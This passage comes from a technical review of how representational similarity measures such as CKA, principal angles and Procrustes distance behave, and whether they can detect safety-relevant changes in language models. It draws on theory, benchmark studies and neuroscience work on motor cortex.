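The two subspaces are identical at ten dimensions and barely distinguishable from random ones at 400. The overlap at 2,048 dimensions is four times the overlap at 400, but almost all of it is due to chance. A single overlap score is therefore hard to interpret without the number of dimensions and the chance level, and a curve showing the overlap at several cut-offs is better.

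When the dimensions of two subspaces add up to more than d, the subspaces must share at least k₁ + k₂ − d dimensions. For example, a floor and a wall are both two-dimensional, and in a three-dimensional room they meet in a line. Aubrun notes that random subspaces almost surely share exactly this minimum. Two 2,500-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space must share at least 904 dimensions, so their overlap is at least 0.36. If a researcher first compresses the activations, much smaller subspaces must also intersect. After a reduction to 100 principal components, any two 60-dimensional subspaces share at least 20 dimensions.

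Keeping more dimensions also brings in directions that the data can't estimate reliably. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (Kang, Canatar and Chung, 2025) describes a sharp threshold in a closely related setting. If a component stands out enough from a uniform background, its estimated direction stays close to the true one, but below the threshold the estimate mixes with the background and is almost unrelated to the true direction. The same mathematics applies to principal directions estimated from a limited number of prompts. With 4,096 dimensions, 1,000 prompts and a background variance of 1, a direction needs a variance of more than about 3 to be recovered at all. If safety behaviour uses a direction with less variance than that, two estimates of the same safety subspace can have a low overlap because neither estimate includes that direction.

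### CKA compares arrangements of prompts

Principal angles require both subspaces to lie in the same space with the same axes. Separately trained networks have no common axes and may differ in their number of dimensions. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, avoid this problem by comparing the relations between inputs within each network.

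To compute linear CKA, a researcher runs the same P prompts through both networks and records one activation per prompt from each. Subtracting each network's average activation centres the data. The dot products between all pairs of prompts then form a P × P Gram matrix for each network, K for the first and L for the second. A large positive entry means that the network represents two prompts similarly. CKA is the cosine between the two matrices, treated as long lists of numbers:

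CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

For example, take four prompts, one harmful and one harmless in each of English and French. The first network has two dimensions, one that is +1 for harmful prompts and −1 for harmless ones, and another that is +1 for English and −1 for French. Its Gram matrix has a 2 for each prompt with itself, a −2 for pairs that differ in both harmfulness and language, and a 0 for the rest. The second network has only the harm dimension, so its matrix has a 1 for pairs that match in harmfulness and a −1 for pairs that don't. Multiplying the two matrices entry by entry and adding up the products gives 16. The squared entries add up to 32 for the first matrix and 16 for the second, so CKA is 16/√(32 × 16), or about 0.71.

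If the second network had kept only the language dimension, the score would also be 0.71, because CKA depends on how much of the arrangement survives and not on what the network uses it for.

CKA requires both networks to process the same prompts, because its formula multiplies the entry for prompts i and j in one similarity matrix by the entry for the same two prompts in the other. This suits a comparison of a model before and after safety training, or of two layers of one model. If CKA were used to compare harmful with harmless prompts inside one model, the rows of the two matrices would belong to different prompts, and shuffling one set would change the score without changing any activations. Matching each harmful prompt with a harmless one on the same topic would fix the pairing, but the score would then measure whether the two sets are arranged similarly by topic. Principal angles, unlike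 CKA, can measure whether harmful and harmless prompts occupy different subspaces.

### What CKA ignores

Kornblith and colleagues note that CKA stays the same when a representation is rotated or reflected, which includes any reordering of the neurons, and when all activations are multiplied by the same number. Because the data are centred, adding the same vector to every prompt's activations also does not change CKA.

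The differences that CKA ignores can all be unimportant between networks trained from different random starting points, but some of them matter a lot in safety training. In the steering experiments described earlier, adding the refusal direction to a chat model's activations made it refuse harmless instructions. At the layer where the vector is added, every prompt's activation shifts by the same amount, so the CKA between the steered and unsteered models is exactly 1. CKA would also stay at 1 if training rotated a layer's whole activation space by 40 degrees, but a probe fitted before training might stop working.

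CKA is sensitive to stretching some axes more than others. For example, if a representation has two uncorrelated features with equal variance and one is made ten times larger, the CKA between the original and the stretched version is about 0.71, even though a later layer could easily undo the change. Kornblith and colleagues chose this sensitivity deliberately. They prove that when the network has at least as many dimensions as there are prompts, a measure that ignores every reversible linear transformation gives almost all representations the same score, because some such transformation turns almost any representation into any other.

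### CKA as a weighted sum of overlaps

CKA and subspace overlap are closely related. Every Gram matrix has a set of eigenvectors, each with an eigenvalue. Here an eigenvector is a pattern across the prompts, such as "high for the harmful ones, low for the rest", and its eigenvalue is proportional to the variance of the matching principal component of the activations. Kornblith and colleagues rewrote CKA in these terms, and Kang and colleagues built their analysis on the result:

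CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢ μⱼ (uᵢ · wⱼ)² / √(Σ λᵢ² × Σ μⱼ²)

The uᵢ and wⱼ are the unit-length eigenvectors of the two networks' Gram matrices, and λᵢ and μⱼ are their eigenvalues. Subspace overlap averages the same kind of squared dot products, but its vectors are directions in activation space, while these are patterns across prompts. If both networks had k components of equal variance, CKA would be exactly the overlap of two k-dimensional subspaces. Otherwise, CKA weights each squared dot product by the product of the two eigenvalues, so high-variance components dominate.

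This weighting makes it easy to miss a small component. Suppose a layer has one component with an eigenvalue of 10 and fifty with an eigenvalue of 1. The squared eigenvalues add up to 150. If training deletes one of the fifty small components and leaves everything else alone, the new total is 149. All the remaining eigenvectors match perfectly, so

CKA = 149/√(150 × 149) = √(149/150) ≈ 0.997

Removing any one of the small components gives the same CKA, 0.997. The score would be that high even if the removed component carried all of the model's safety behaviour and the behaviour was completely lost. Deleting all fifty small components would leave a CKA of 0.82, while deleting the one large component would reduce it to 0.58, even if that component tracked only prompt length.

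Real networks show a similar pattern. Kornblith and colleagues compared two image classifiers trained from different starting points and found that the components both networks shared were mainly those with the largest eigenvalues. The next-to-last layer had about ten such components, the same as the number of image classes.

The prompts determine which components are large. If a feature has one value for harmful prompts and another for harmless ones, its variance is proportional to f(1 − f), where f is the fraction of prompts that are harmful. Raising that fraction from 1% to 50% multiplies the variance by about 25, so if the deleted component had an eigenvalue of 1 at 1%, it would have an eigenvalue of about 25 at 50%. Deleting it would then lower CKA to about 0.44, if the other components were unchanged. A high CKA on ordinary text is therefore very weak evidence that safety training left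 the representation of harm unchanged. Even with a balanced set of prompts, CKA may miss a safety feature that has little variance.

Harvey and Lipshutz (2024) reach a similar conclusion in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* by showing that CKA measures how well the best linear readouts from two representations agree, on average, across a distribution of tasks. Telling harmful from harmless prompts is only one of those tasks, so it can fail while the average barely changes. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) adds that CKA and related measures were not designed to show that two networks work by the same mechanism.

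### The chance level of CKA

CKA is above zero even for unrelated representations. With few prompts and many dimensions, almost any two activations are nearly orthogonal after centring, so both Gram matrices have large diagonals and small entries elsewhere. The matrices are therefore similar whatever the networks represent.

For two unrelated representations, the expected score is roughly D/(P + D), where P is the number of prompts and D is the effective number of dimensions defined in the previous section. If the activations vary equally in all 4,096 dimensions, this chance score is 0.98 with 100 prompts. If their effective dimension is only 100, it is 0.5 with 100 prompts and 0.09 with 1,000. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) confirms that the chance score depends on the effective dimension rather than the network's width, and its predictions matched measured scores with median errors below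 0.1%.

The same effect inflates the score of related representations too. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) proves that, for a model of random data with a fixed number of prompts, widening the networks pushes CKA towards 1 regardless of the true similarity. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) found that adding random noise to a representation, or shuffling which inputs correspond, could raise the score.

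One remedy is a permutation test, in which the researcher repeatedly shuffles the order of the prompts in one network, recomputes CKA and compares the real score with the shuffled ones. The other is debiased CKA, which uses a corrected estimate of the similarity between the Gram matrices. Its chance level is zero and it can be negative. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) tested standard and debiased CKA on random data and recommends the debiased version when dimensions far outnumber samples, which is common in safety studies that use a few hundred prompts. Neither remedy changes the weighting by variance, so deleting the safety component would still leave CKA at 0.997 even with unlimited prompts.

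Neuroscientists often have the opposite problem, because they can record only a small share of the neurons in a brain region. Kang and colleagues show that sampling too few neurons distorts the eigenvectors and makes CKA underestimate the similarity of the full populations. This matters less for language models, where researchers can record every activation in a layer.

### Identical features with a low CKA

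CKA can also be low when two networks represent exactly the same features. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) show how this follows from superposition.

They assume that a network with m neurons stores n features as y = Az. Here z lists the feature values for one input, y is the activation, and each column of A is the direction of one feature. The second network has the same features but different directions. The similarity between two inputs within a network is then zᵢᵀGzⱼ, where G = AᵀA is the Gram matrix of the feature directions, which Miller and colleagues used to calculate interference. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, then with many inputs the feature values average out of the formula, leaving

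CKA ≈ tr(G₁G₂) / √(tr(G₁²) × tr(G₂²))

tr(G₁G₂) is the sum of the products of matching entries, so CKA is again a cosine between two matrices. Here the matrices describe how each network packs its features together, so CKA measures whether the two networks have the same pattern of interference.

Two networks can store the same features and still have a CKA of 0.5. In a small example, each network stores four features in two dimensions, as two pairs of opposite directions. The first network pairs feature 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, while the second pairs 1 with 3 and 2 with 4. Each Gram matrix has four 1s on the diagonal and four −1s elsewhere, but the −1s are in different places. The nonzero entries coincide only on the diagonal, so CKA is 4/8 = 0.5.

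For independent random encodings, we can estimate the score from the cosines in the previous section. If all feature directions have length 1, each Gram matrix has n diagonal entries equal to 1 and n(n − 1) off-diagonal entries whose squares average 1/m. The products of corresponding off-diagonal entries in the two networks' matrices are as often positive as negative, so they cancel on average. The expected score is therefore about n / (n + n(n − 1)/m), or roughly m/(m + n). Liu and colleagues derive the same result for directions of varying length. When the features far outnumber the neurons, the expected score is close to m/n.

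The Gemma example from the previous section has 2,304 neurons and 65,536 features, which would give a score of about 0.03. Equal numbers of neurons and features would still give only about 0.5, because random directions aren't exactly orthogonal even when there are enough dimensions for them to be.

Liu and colleagues checked the formula by simulation. They generated 1,000 features, with 2 to 64 active on any input, and compressed them with 200 independent pairs of random matrices at each network size. The measured CKA closely followed the predictions. Two related measures, linear regression and a correlation between tables of pairwise similarities, behaved similarly.

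The low scores don't necessarily mean that information is missing. With non-linear decoding, on the order of k ln(n/k) neurons are enough to recover n features when only k are active at once. For 1,000 features with 16 active, that is about 66 neurons, though the exact threshold may differ by a constant factor. The predicted CKA at 66 neurons is only 0.06.

### Rank inversion

Compression can lower some CKA scores more than others and even reverse their order, so adjusting for it is not simple. The pair of networks above had all four features in common and a CKA of 0.5. In a second pair, each network uses three dimensions. One stores features 1, 2 and 3 at right angles, and the other stores features 2, 3 and 4 at right angles. This pair shares only two features, but its CKA is 2/3.

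Liu and colleagues found the same reversal, which they call rank inversion, in larger simulations. Each network had 1,000 features, and each pair of networks shared 70% to 100% of them. Some pairs with identical features included a more heavily compressed network and so scored lower than some pairs whose features partly differed. Ranking models by CKA can therefore give a different order from ranking them by how many features they share.

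### Recovering the features with sparse autoencoders

If superposition is lowering the scores, undoing it should raise them. A sparse autoencoder like the one in the Gemma example is meant to undo it. An encoder turns each activation into a longer list of numbers, all but a few of them zero, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from that list. Training reduces the error in the rebuilt activation. If this works well, each entry in the list corresponds to one feature, and researchers can compare the lists instead of the raw activations.

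Liu and colleagues first gave the autoencoder the true features during training. Similarity based on the recovered features stayed near 1 as long as the network had enough neurons to recover them, while similarity based on raw activations fell with compression. Autoencoders given only the activations, as they would be in practice, restored most of the lost similarity. These tests used linear regression, which measures how well one representation predicts another, so they support the explanation but don't directly show that CKA recovers.

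Their evidence from real networks is weaker. For most pairs of layers from the vision models DINO and CLIP, one model's autoencoder features predicted the other model's activations better than the first model's raw activations did. But the autoencoders had been trained jointly, partly to rebuild each model's activations from the other model's features, so some improvement was to be expected even without superposition.

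In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) avoided this problem by training a separate autoencoder for each network. They mainly used soft matching, which pairs the neurons of two networks and averages the correlations between them. Mixing features lowers this score too. If a neuron in one network responds to a single feature and its partner responds equally to three, their correlation is at most 1/√3, or about 0.58.

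In the toy models, which were trained on data with 64 features, autoencoders raised the matching score a lot for networks with 16 or 32 neurons. With 8 neurons the score fell, possibly because the two networks had stored different features. Among image classifiers, the score rose at both layers tested for two copies of a vision transformer trained from different starting points. For two copies of ResNet50, it rose at a deep layer but fell at an intermediate one. Autoencoder features from ResNet50 predicted human brain responses to images 13.9% better than its neurons did; for the transformer, the improvement was 3.5%.

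Longon and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can check how a real network arranges its features, so an autoencoder may have built new features instead of uncovering existing ones. Soft matching also depends on individual neurons, whereas CKA ignores rotations, so a higher matching score doesn't imply a higher CKA. Their work does show, more broadly, that the way networks store features can hide similarities between the networks.

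### When the superposition result applies

The m/n result assumes that activations are linear combinations of features, that the features are white (uncorrelated and with equal variance), and that each network's feature directions are independent of the other's.

The second assumption clearly fails in language models, where features such as "weapon" and "harmful request" tend to occur together and some features are much more common than others. Liu and colleagues expect the general conclusion to hold anyway. But when variances are unequal, rare features get less weight, so the weighting problem from the deleted-component example occurs in addition to the effect of superposition.

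There is also a theoretical case against independent encodings. Yamins and Nayebi (2026) argue in *Contravariance Theory* that hard tasks leave few efficient solutions. They prove that if two networks are linear transformations of each other at two adjacent layers, and the task makes real use of every neuron's non-linearity, then their individual neurons must match except for order and scale. The two theorems don't contradict each other, because independent random encodings of more features than neurons generally aren't linear transformations of each other. A further result extends the match from the final layer back through the network, which would rule out independent encodings in networks that meet its conditions. One condition is that the network uses no more neurons than the task requires, and whether large language models come close to that is unclear.

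For safety training, the independence assumption is the least realistic of the three. A safety-trained model starts from the base model's weights and inherits its feature directions, so its CKA with the base model should be far above m/n. A high score may mostly reflect this shared origin. A drop could mean that training changed which features the model represents, or only how it packs them together. Autoencoders could help distinguish these two changes, but Liu and colleagues caution that two autoencoders trained on identical data can learn different features. Applying a single autoencoder to both models would avoid that problem, if it reconstructs both sets of activations well.

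## Tests of the measures where the right answer is known

The previous section described weaknesses of CKA found through formulas and small examples. To find out how much they matter, researchers have computed the score on pairs of representations built to have a known relationship. Most of these tests are about CKA, and many include the Procrustes distance for comparison. This distance is the gap that remains after scaling two sets of activations to the same overall size and rotating one to match the other as closely as possible.

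### The task CKA was built for

Kornblith and colleagues designed CKA to find corresponding layers in different networks. They trained ten copies of an image classifier from different random starting points. For each layer of one copy, they looked for the most similar layer in another and counted a success if both were at the same depth. CKA had a success rate of 99.3%, compared with 45.4% for linear regression. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), an older method that looks for pairs of directions whose activations correlate best, had a success rate between 1.4% and 15.1%, depending on the version.

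CKA also revealed a real defect in a classifier that Kornblith and colleagues had made eight times deeper by repeating layers. The deeper network was less accurate, and CKA showed that more than half of its layers were very similar to the last one. Linear probes supported this, because their accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network. CKA had much less of an advantage in transformers, where every measure passed the layer-matching test and one version of CCA was among the best.

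Neuroscientists compare artificial networks with brain recordings to learn how the brain computes. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, tested this method by replacing the recordings with activations from a known network and checking which of six candidate architectures matched best. CKA ranked the correct architecture first for every target tested, while linear regression chose a wrong one at several layers. But some wrong candidates scored nearly as high as the correct one, even in a case where the correct one had exactly the same weights as the target.

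They then removed the exact match from the candidates and compared 12 convolutional networks with 14 vision transformers. CKA scores did not differ significantly between the two families at seven layers of one convolutional target and seven layers of one transformer target. So CKA works well for picking the closest match from a list, but a high score is weak evidence about a network's mechanism.

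In these tests, the representations differed in many ways at once. Safety researchers more often want to know whether one specific piece of information has changed, which is a harder test for CKA.

### Removing components until a probe fails

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, deleted principal components from the 768-dimensional last layer of the language model BERT, starting with the smallest. As they did so, they measured how well a linear probe could tell positive from negative film reviews. They counted a change as detectable once a similarity measure showed a bigger difference than it does between two BERT models trained from different random seeds.

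| Measure | Components deleted before the change was detectable | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

The probe started at 80% accuracy, and guessing would give 50%. CKA did not change detectably until only about 23 of the 768 components were left, and by then the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing.

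Projection-weighted CCA was the most sensitive measure in this test, but it also reacted strongly to differences that hardly matter. By this measure, layer 7 of one BERT model was further from layer 7 of another than from any other layer of the first model. But probe accuracy depended much more on the layer than on the random seed.

Ding and colleagues computed the rank correlation between each measure and a difference in performance. When the models differed in layer depth and random seed, CKA had the highest correlations, 0.88 and 0.91 on two probing tasks. When they differed in the number of deleted components, CKA's correlation was 0.75, compared with 0.86 for Procrustes and 0.87 for projection-weighted CCA. CKA also had the lowest correlation (0.46 against 0.55 and 0.57) on a set of fine-tuned models that performed alike on familiar data but very differently on unfamiliar sentences.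 In a harder version, where both the pretraining and fine-tuning seeds varied, no measure had a correlation above 0.25.

The 97% figure depends on the threshold. Two BERT models trained from different seeds are quite far apart, so only a large change exceeds the distance between them. A safety-trained model starts from its base model's weights, so a researcher could use a lower threshold, such as the change in CKA after an equal amount of harmless fine-tuning. CKA might then detect much smaller losses, although it would still give little weight to the small components.

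### Noise optimised to match brain recordings

Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, started with random numbers and adjusted them to maximise their similarity to neural recordings from five experiments on monkeys. As the similarity score rose, they checked whether a linear classifier could read task variables from the adjusted numbers as well as from the recorded neurons. In two of the experiments, the variable was whether the monkey had to attend to the colour or the motion of moving dots.

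For one of these two datasets, CKA came close to its maximum of 1 while the classifier still did worse than on the real recordings. There was also no general threshold for a good score, so a rule such as "above 0.9 means similar" has no general justification. A rescaled Procrustes score of 0.5 could be good enough for one dataset, while another needed more than 0.8. Within a single dataset, the score at which task information was well encoded ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1, depending on the measure.

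The cause is the weighting by variance. Cloos and colleagues derived what happens when someone replaces one principal component with noise of the same variance. If λₖ is the variance of that component and the sums run over all components, then

CKA ≈ 1 − λₖ² / Σλᵢ²

For normalised Bures similarity, which is closely related to the Procrustes distance, the loss is λₖ / Σλᵢ, without the squares. In the previous section's example, a layer had one component with eigenvalue 10 and fifty with eigenvalue 1. Replacing one of the small components with noise gives a CKA of 0.993 and a Bures similarity of 0.983. The rescaled Procrustes score is 0.88 because it applies an arccosine to the Bures similarity, which magnifies small departures from 1. The arccosine explains much of the difference between this score and CKA, since applying it to CKA would give 0.93.

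Cloos and colleagues also optimised CKA and the Procrustes score together on one of the datasets. A high Procrustes score guaranteed a high CKA, but the Procrustes score could vary widely when CKA was high.

These experiments show that CKA can be high even when information is missing, but not how often this happens in networks that nobody optimised for the score. Cloos and colleagues acknowledge that some of the results may reflect the optimisation method rather than the measures. However, they got very similar curves when they replaced the recordings with random data that had the same variance in each component. The effect seems to come from unequal variances rather than anything specific to brains, so it probably applies to language models too.

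### Moving some of the points

CKA can also be low when very little of importance has changed. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved this for a simple change they call subset translation. Take a centred set of activations X and leave a fraction ρ of them, the subset S, where they are. Move all the others by the same distance c in the same direction, and call the result X′. As c grows,

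CKA(X, X′) → [ρ / (1 − ρ)] × [‖mean of S‖² / average of ‖x‖² over X] × √D

where D is the effective number of dimensions of X. The direction of the move does not appear in the formula. Once the distance is large enough, nearly all the variance in X′ comes from the gap between the moved and unmoved points. The Gram matrix of X′ then shows little except which group each input belongs to, and CKA measures how much of the original arrangement this one grouping explains.

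A single outlier can bring CKA close to zero. Because CKA centres the data, moving one point away from the rest is equivalent to moving the rest away from it, so ρ is 1/n for n inputs. With 10,000 inputs, the first factor is about 0.0001. If the outlier originally had an average squared length and D is 25, CKA falls towards 0.0005, although the other 9,999 activations have not moved relative to one another.

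The outlier has to be extreme, though. In this example, CKA would drop to about 0.7 once the point had moved 45 times the typical length of a centred activation. With only 100 inputs, moving it 4.5 times that length would be enough, so one unusual prompt can lower CKA much more in a small study.

Davari and colleagues confirmed the effect in an image classifier. They moved the activations of one class in a direction that kept the classes separable by the same boundaries. CKA between the original and altered activations fell to nearly zero, even though a single linear classifier could still sort both with over 90% accuracy.

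They then retrained a classifier to keep its original outputs while changing the CKA scores between its own layers. Accuracy fell from 85.9% to 85.5% when they raised the scores between all layers, and to 85.4% when they lowered them. With a non-linear version of CKA, the lowest accuracy was 84.3%. They could also make the table of scores look like a Christmas tree or a carrot with almost no loss of accuracy. In the network with raised scores, training had moved a group of images from one class far away from the rest, much as in the theorem, although the training objective didn't specify this method.

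The manipulation was deliberate, and Davari and colleagues say that some of the problematic changes may not occur in many applications. They do not want to cast doubt on all uses of CKA. Their warning applies most to models whose training history is unknown or inconsistent, including many that researchers download.

### High scores for unrelated data

Experiments also show that ordinary CKA has a high chance level when there are few inputs and many dimensions. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* demonstrated this by comparing a random matrix of 1,024 inputs and 1,024 features with other random matrices that had between 10 and 250,000 features. An approximation quoted in the paper predicts that CKA rises from about 0.07 to 0.71 over this range.

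Debiased CKA first sets the diagonal of each Gram matrix, the main source of the inflation, to zero. It then replaces every other entry with

K̃ᵢⱼ = Kᵢⱼ − (rᵢ + rⱼ)/(n − 2) + t/[(n − 1)(n − 2)]

where rᵢ is the sum of row i, t is the sum of the whole matrix and n is the number of inputs. The last two terms centre the data in a way that allows for the missing diagonal. Debiased CKA is the cosine between the two corrected matrices.

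The paper's main example compares two image classifiers with human brain activity. Three people had viewed pictures of 720 kinds of object in an fMRI scanner, which measures brain activity through blood flow, and the classifiers processed the same pictures. As controls, the researchers shuffled the brain responses so that they no longer matched the pictures, or replaced them with random numbers. Ordinary CKA gave high scores for the random numbers, and only slightly higher scores for the real responses than for the shuffled ones. With MEG, which records the brain's magnetic fields, real and shuffled data scored the same.

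Debiased CKA was about zero for both controls and slightly positive for the real fMRI data. It also reproduced the earlier finding that early visual areas resemble early layers and later areas resemble later layers. It showed no similarity for the MEG data, but the researchers cleaned those recordings with only one method and expect similarity to be easier to detect in less noisy data.

Debiasing does not help when the similarity is real but comes from the inputs. In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues scrambled two image classifiers by adding large random numbers to their weights. Using 20 images, they found a CKA of 0.99 between the first layers of the scrambled networks, compared with 0.95 for a pretrained classifier and its fine-tuned version. Similar images produce similar activations in early layers almost regardless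 of what the network does, so both scrambled networks largely preserved the similarities between the images.

Cui and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting the part of each Gram matrix that could be predicted from the similarity between the raw images. The scores became 0.43 for the scrambled networks and 0.72 for the trained pair, which is the expected order. In a test on 50 pairs of trained networks, the correction raised the average share that scored significantly higher than random pairs from 24% to 50%. In the deepest part of the network, no pair scored significantly higher than random pairs with or without the correction, possibly because the two training datasets contained different kinds of image.

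### Results across many measures and models

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest comparison, covering 24 similarity measures, 14 network architectures and six tests. Two tests checked whether a measure tracks differences in models' accuracy or predictions. The other four checked whether it can group models that had the same kind of training, or put the layers of one network in order. No measure was best everywhere. CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for vision models and 11th for networks that process graphs.

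The overall ranking doesn't show how poorly the measures can perform on language models, a weakness that matters for safety. In one test, Klabunde and colleagues added artificial clues to the training data that gave away the correct label with varying reliability. A good measure should rate two models as more similar if their clues were equally reliable. On a scale where 1 is perfect, CKA scored 1.00 for an image classifier and a graph network, but only 0.38 for BERT models trained on film reviews. The best score on the BERT test was 0.64, reached by three measures based on which inputs lie closest together. In other tests on BERT models, CKA put layers in order almost perfectly (0.96), but its correlation with differences in accuracy was about zero (−0.06).

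These figures cover one language model and one dataset, and nearly all the benchmark's tests use only the last hidden layer. Klabunde and colleagues also note that they cannot fully control what a model learns. Two models that behave identically may differ internally, so the benchmark might penalise a measure for detecting a real difference. Still, the results agree with Ding and colleagues' finding that CKA is good at telling layers apart but less reliable at detecting that two otherwise similar language models use different information.

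### Estimation error

Even a suitable measure can give the wrong answer if the sample is too small. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, proved that CKA has no unbiased estimator when researchers sample both inputs and neurons. Debiasing can reduce the error but cannot remove it completely. They studied the centered kernel distance (CKD) instead, which uses the same ingredients as CKA but subtracts where CKA divides:

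CKD² = ⟨K, K⟩ + ⟨L, L⟩ − 2⟨K, L⟩

Here ⟨K, L⟩ is the average product of matching entries in the two centred Gram matrices. Each of the three terms has an unbiased estimate, so their sum does too. With M inputs, and N₁ and N₂ neurons from the two networks, the variance of the estimate is at most

C × (CKD² × ε + ε²), where ε = 1/M + 1/N₁ + 1/N₂

The constant C depends on how extreme the neurons' responses can be. How fast the error shrinks does not depend on the number of input dimensions, so complex inputs such as natural images do not require an impossibly large sample.

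By the same formula, ε is 0.021 with 1,000 inputs and 100 neurons from each network. Ten times as many inputs would lower it only to 0.020, but doubling the neurons would lower it to 0.011. Xiong and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the numbers of inputs and neurons roughly equal when both take equal effort to collect. Their tests on trained image classifiers and recordings from two monkeys showed the same pattern. In language models, usually only the number of prompts is limited.

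Xiong and colleagues do not claim that CKD is a better measure in general. Unlike CKA, it changes when all the activations are multiplied by a constant. It also compares the same Gram matrices as CKA, so even a precise estimate can be insensitive to a small component.

### Implications for a low-variance safety behaviour

None of these experiments tested safety training, so applying their results to it is an inference. Suppose a model's safety behaviour depends on one direction that carries 0.1% of the variance in a layer with an effective dimension of 25. If training replaced the signal along that direction with noise, CKA would still be above 0.9999 and the rescaled Procrustes score would be about 0.97. A high CKA would not show that the signal had survived. The Procrustes score is more sensitive, but harmless fine-tuning might lower it just as much, so any drop needs to be compared with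 the drop from such fine-tuning.

A low CKA would not show that safety is entangled with other abilities either. Jain and colleagues found that safety fine-tuning moved harmful and harmless prompts into separate clusters, which resembles translating a subset of the points. If half of the prompts are harmful and training shifts them all along a previously unused direction, a shift of about 0.9 times the typical activation length would lower CKA to roughly 0.7, even if every other feature stayed the same. The behaviour would still occupy only one direction, but would no longer have low variance across the full set of prompts.

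Small sets of prompts also inflate ordinary CKA. Debiasing would remove most of that inflation, but not the similarity that comes from the prompts themselves. Harmful prompts often share a template or topic, so two models could represent them similarly because of the wording, even if only one model refuses them. CKA's score of 0.38 on BERT suggests that this kind of difference is hard to detect in language models.

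Researchers can test a measure's sensitivity on the model they are studying by removing the refusal direction from a copy of the recorded activations and recomputing the score. If the score barely changes, the measure would probably also miss a training run that erased the same signal, and a high score would give almost no information about refusal.

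## Evidence from brains: orthogonal activity and the effects of inactivation

Neuroscientists also compare subspaces of activity and disable parts of the brain. They have found that two patterns of activity can be almost perfectly orthogonal even though one determines the other, and that silencing a brain area can leave a behaviour intact even when the area carries a strong signal about it.

### Preparing a reach and making it

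Motor cortex, which controls voluntary movement, is active both while a monkey waits to reach for a target and while its arm moves. Elsayed, Lara and colleagues (2016), in *Reorganization between preparatory and movement population responses in motor cortex*, studied how the same neurons contribute to both preparation and movement. They recorded 127 neurons in one monkey and 98 in another. A target appeared in one of eight positions around a central point, and the monkey had to wait for a signal before reaching. They compared 300 milliseconds of activity during the wait with 300 milliseconds around the reach.

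Most neurons were active during both preparation and movement, so the two phases don't rely on separate groups of cells. But neurons that responded alike during preparation mostly did not respond alike during movement. The similarity of two neurons' responses during preparation explained only 11% of the variance in their similarity during movement for one monkey, and 9% for the other.

To compare the subspaces, Elsayed and colleagues found the ten leading principal components of each phase and computed an alignment index:

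A = tr(DᵀCD) / (σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σ₁₀)

C is the covariance matrix of the preparatory activity, and the columns of D are the ten leading directions of the movement activity. The numerator is the preparatory variance that lies in the movement subspace. The denominator is the sum of the ten largest eigenvalues of C, which is the most variance any ten-dimensional subspace could capture. The index is 0 if the movement subspace captures no preparatory variance and 1 if it captures as much as possible.

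Unlike the subspace overlap described earlier, the alignment index weights directions by variance. Suppose preparatory activity has a variance of 9 along the first axis and 1 along the second, while movement activity lies in the plane of the second and third axes. The two planes share the second axis, so their subspace overlap is 0.5. The alignment index is 1/10, because the shared axis carries a tenth of the preparatory variance. The index can therefore be low even when the subspaces share a direction, if that direction carries little variance, just as CKA can stay high when a low-variance direction is lost.

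The index must also be compared with chance. If activity spread evenly over 127 dimensions, ten random directions would capture about 8% of the variance, but real activity is concentrated in far fewer. Elsayed and colleagues therefore drew 10,000 random subspaces according to the covariance of the recorded activity, so high-variance directions were more likely to appear. The measured index was close to zero and significantly below this baseline in both monkeys, so high dimensionality alone can't explain it. Four existing models of motor cortex predicted much more overlap.

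### Orthogonal but linked

The two phases are still closely related. Elsayed and colleagues found two preparatory dimensions and four movement dimensions that were exactly orthogonal and captured 66% to 73% of the variance in their own phases. A linear formula predicted the state in the movement subspace from the earlier state in the preparatory subspace, with an R² of 0.95 for one monkey and 0.97 for the other. The formula also worked well for reaches they had left out of the fit.

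A high R² doesn't prove that preparatory activity causes movement activity. If both patterns only tracked the target's horizontal and vertical position, a linear formula would relate them perfectly even with no causal link between them. But in models of the circuit, the two can be causally linked and still orthogonal.

The simplest such model has two numbers, p and m, and the muscles respond only to m. To prepare a reach of size 3, the model sets p to 3 and leaves m at 0. When the signal comes, a connection copies p into m, and p falls back to 0. Across reaches of different sizes, all the preparatory variance is in p and all the movement variance is in m, so the alignment index is zero. Yet setting p to 0 just before the signal prevents the arm from moving. Elsayed and colleagues built a slightly larger version, with two preparatory and two movement dimensions spread across 127 simulated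 neurons. Its alignment index was 0.04.

*Optimal anticipatory control as a theory of motor preparation* (Kao, Sadabadi and Hennequin, 2021) models a single network of 200 connected neurons that drives a simulated arm. The movement unfolds from the network's state when preparation ends, so preparing means steering the network into a suitable state. Kao and colleagues call directions of network activity "immediately potent" if they move the arm at once and "prospectively potent" if they change the movement that follows. A preparatory state can determine the whole reach without having any immediate effect. Only about eight of the 200 dimensions matter much for the coming movement.

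Kao and colleagues trained ten copies of each of three types of network. All had a low alignment index when the preparatory input continuously corrected the network's state. When the input was constant, the index rose to near the random baseline, although the networks still made the correct movements if they had enough time to prepare. Preparation set the starting state for movement in both cases, so the index did not show whether preparation and movement were linked.

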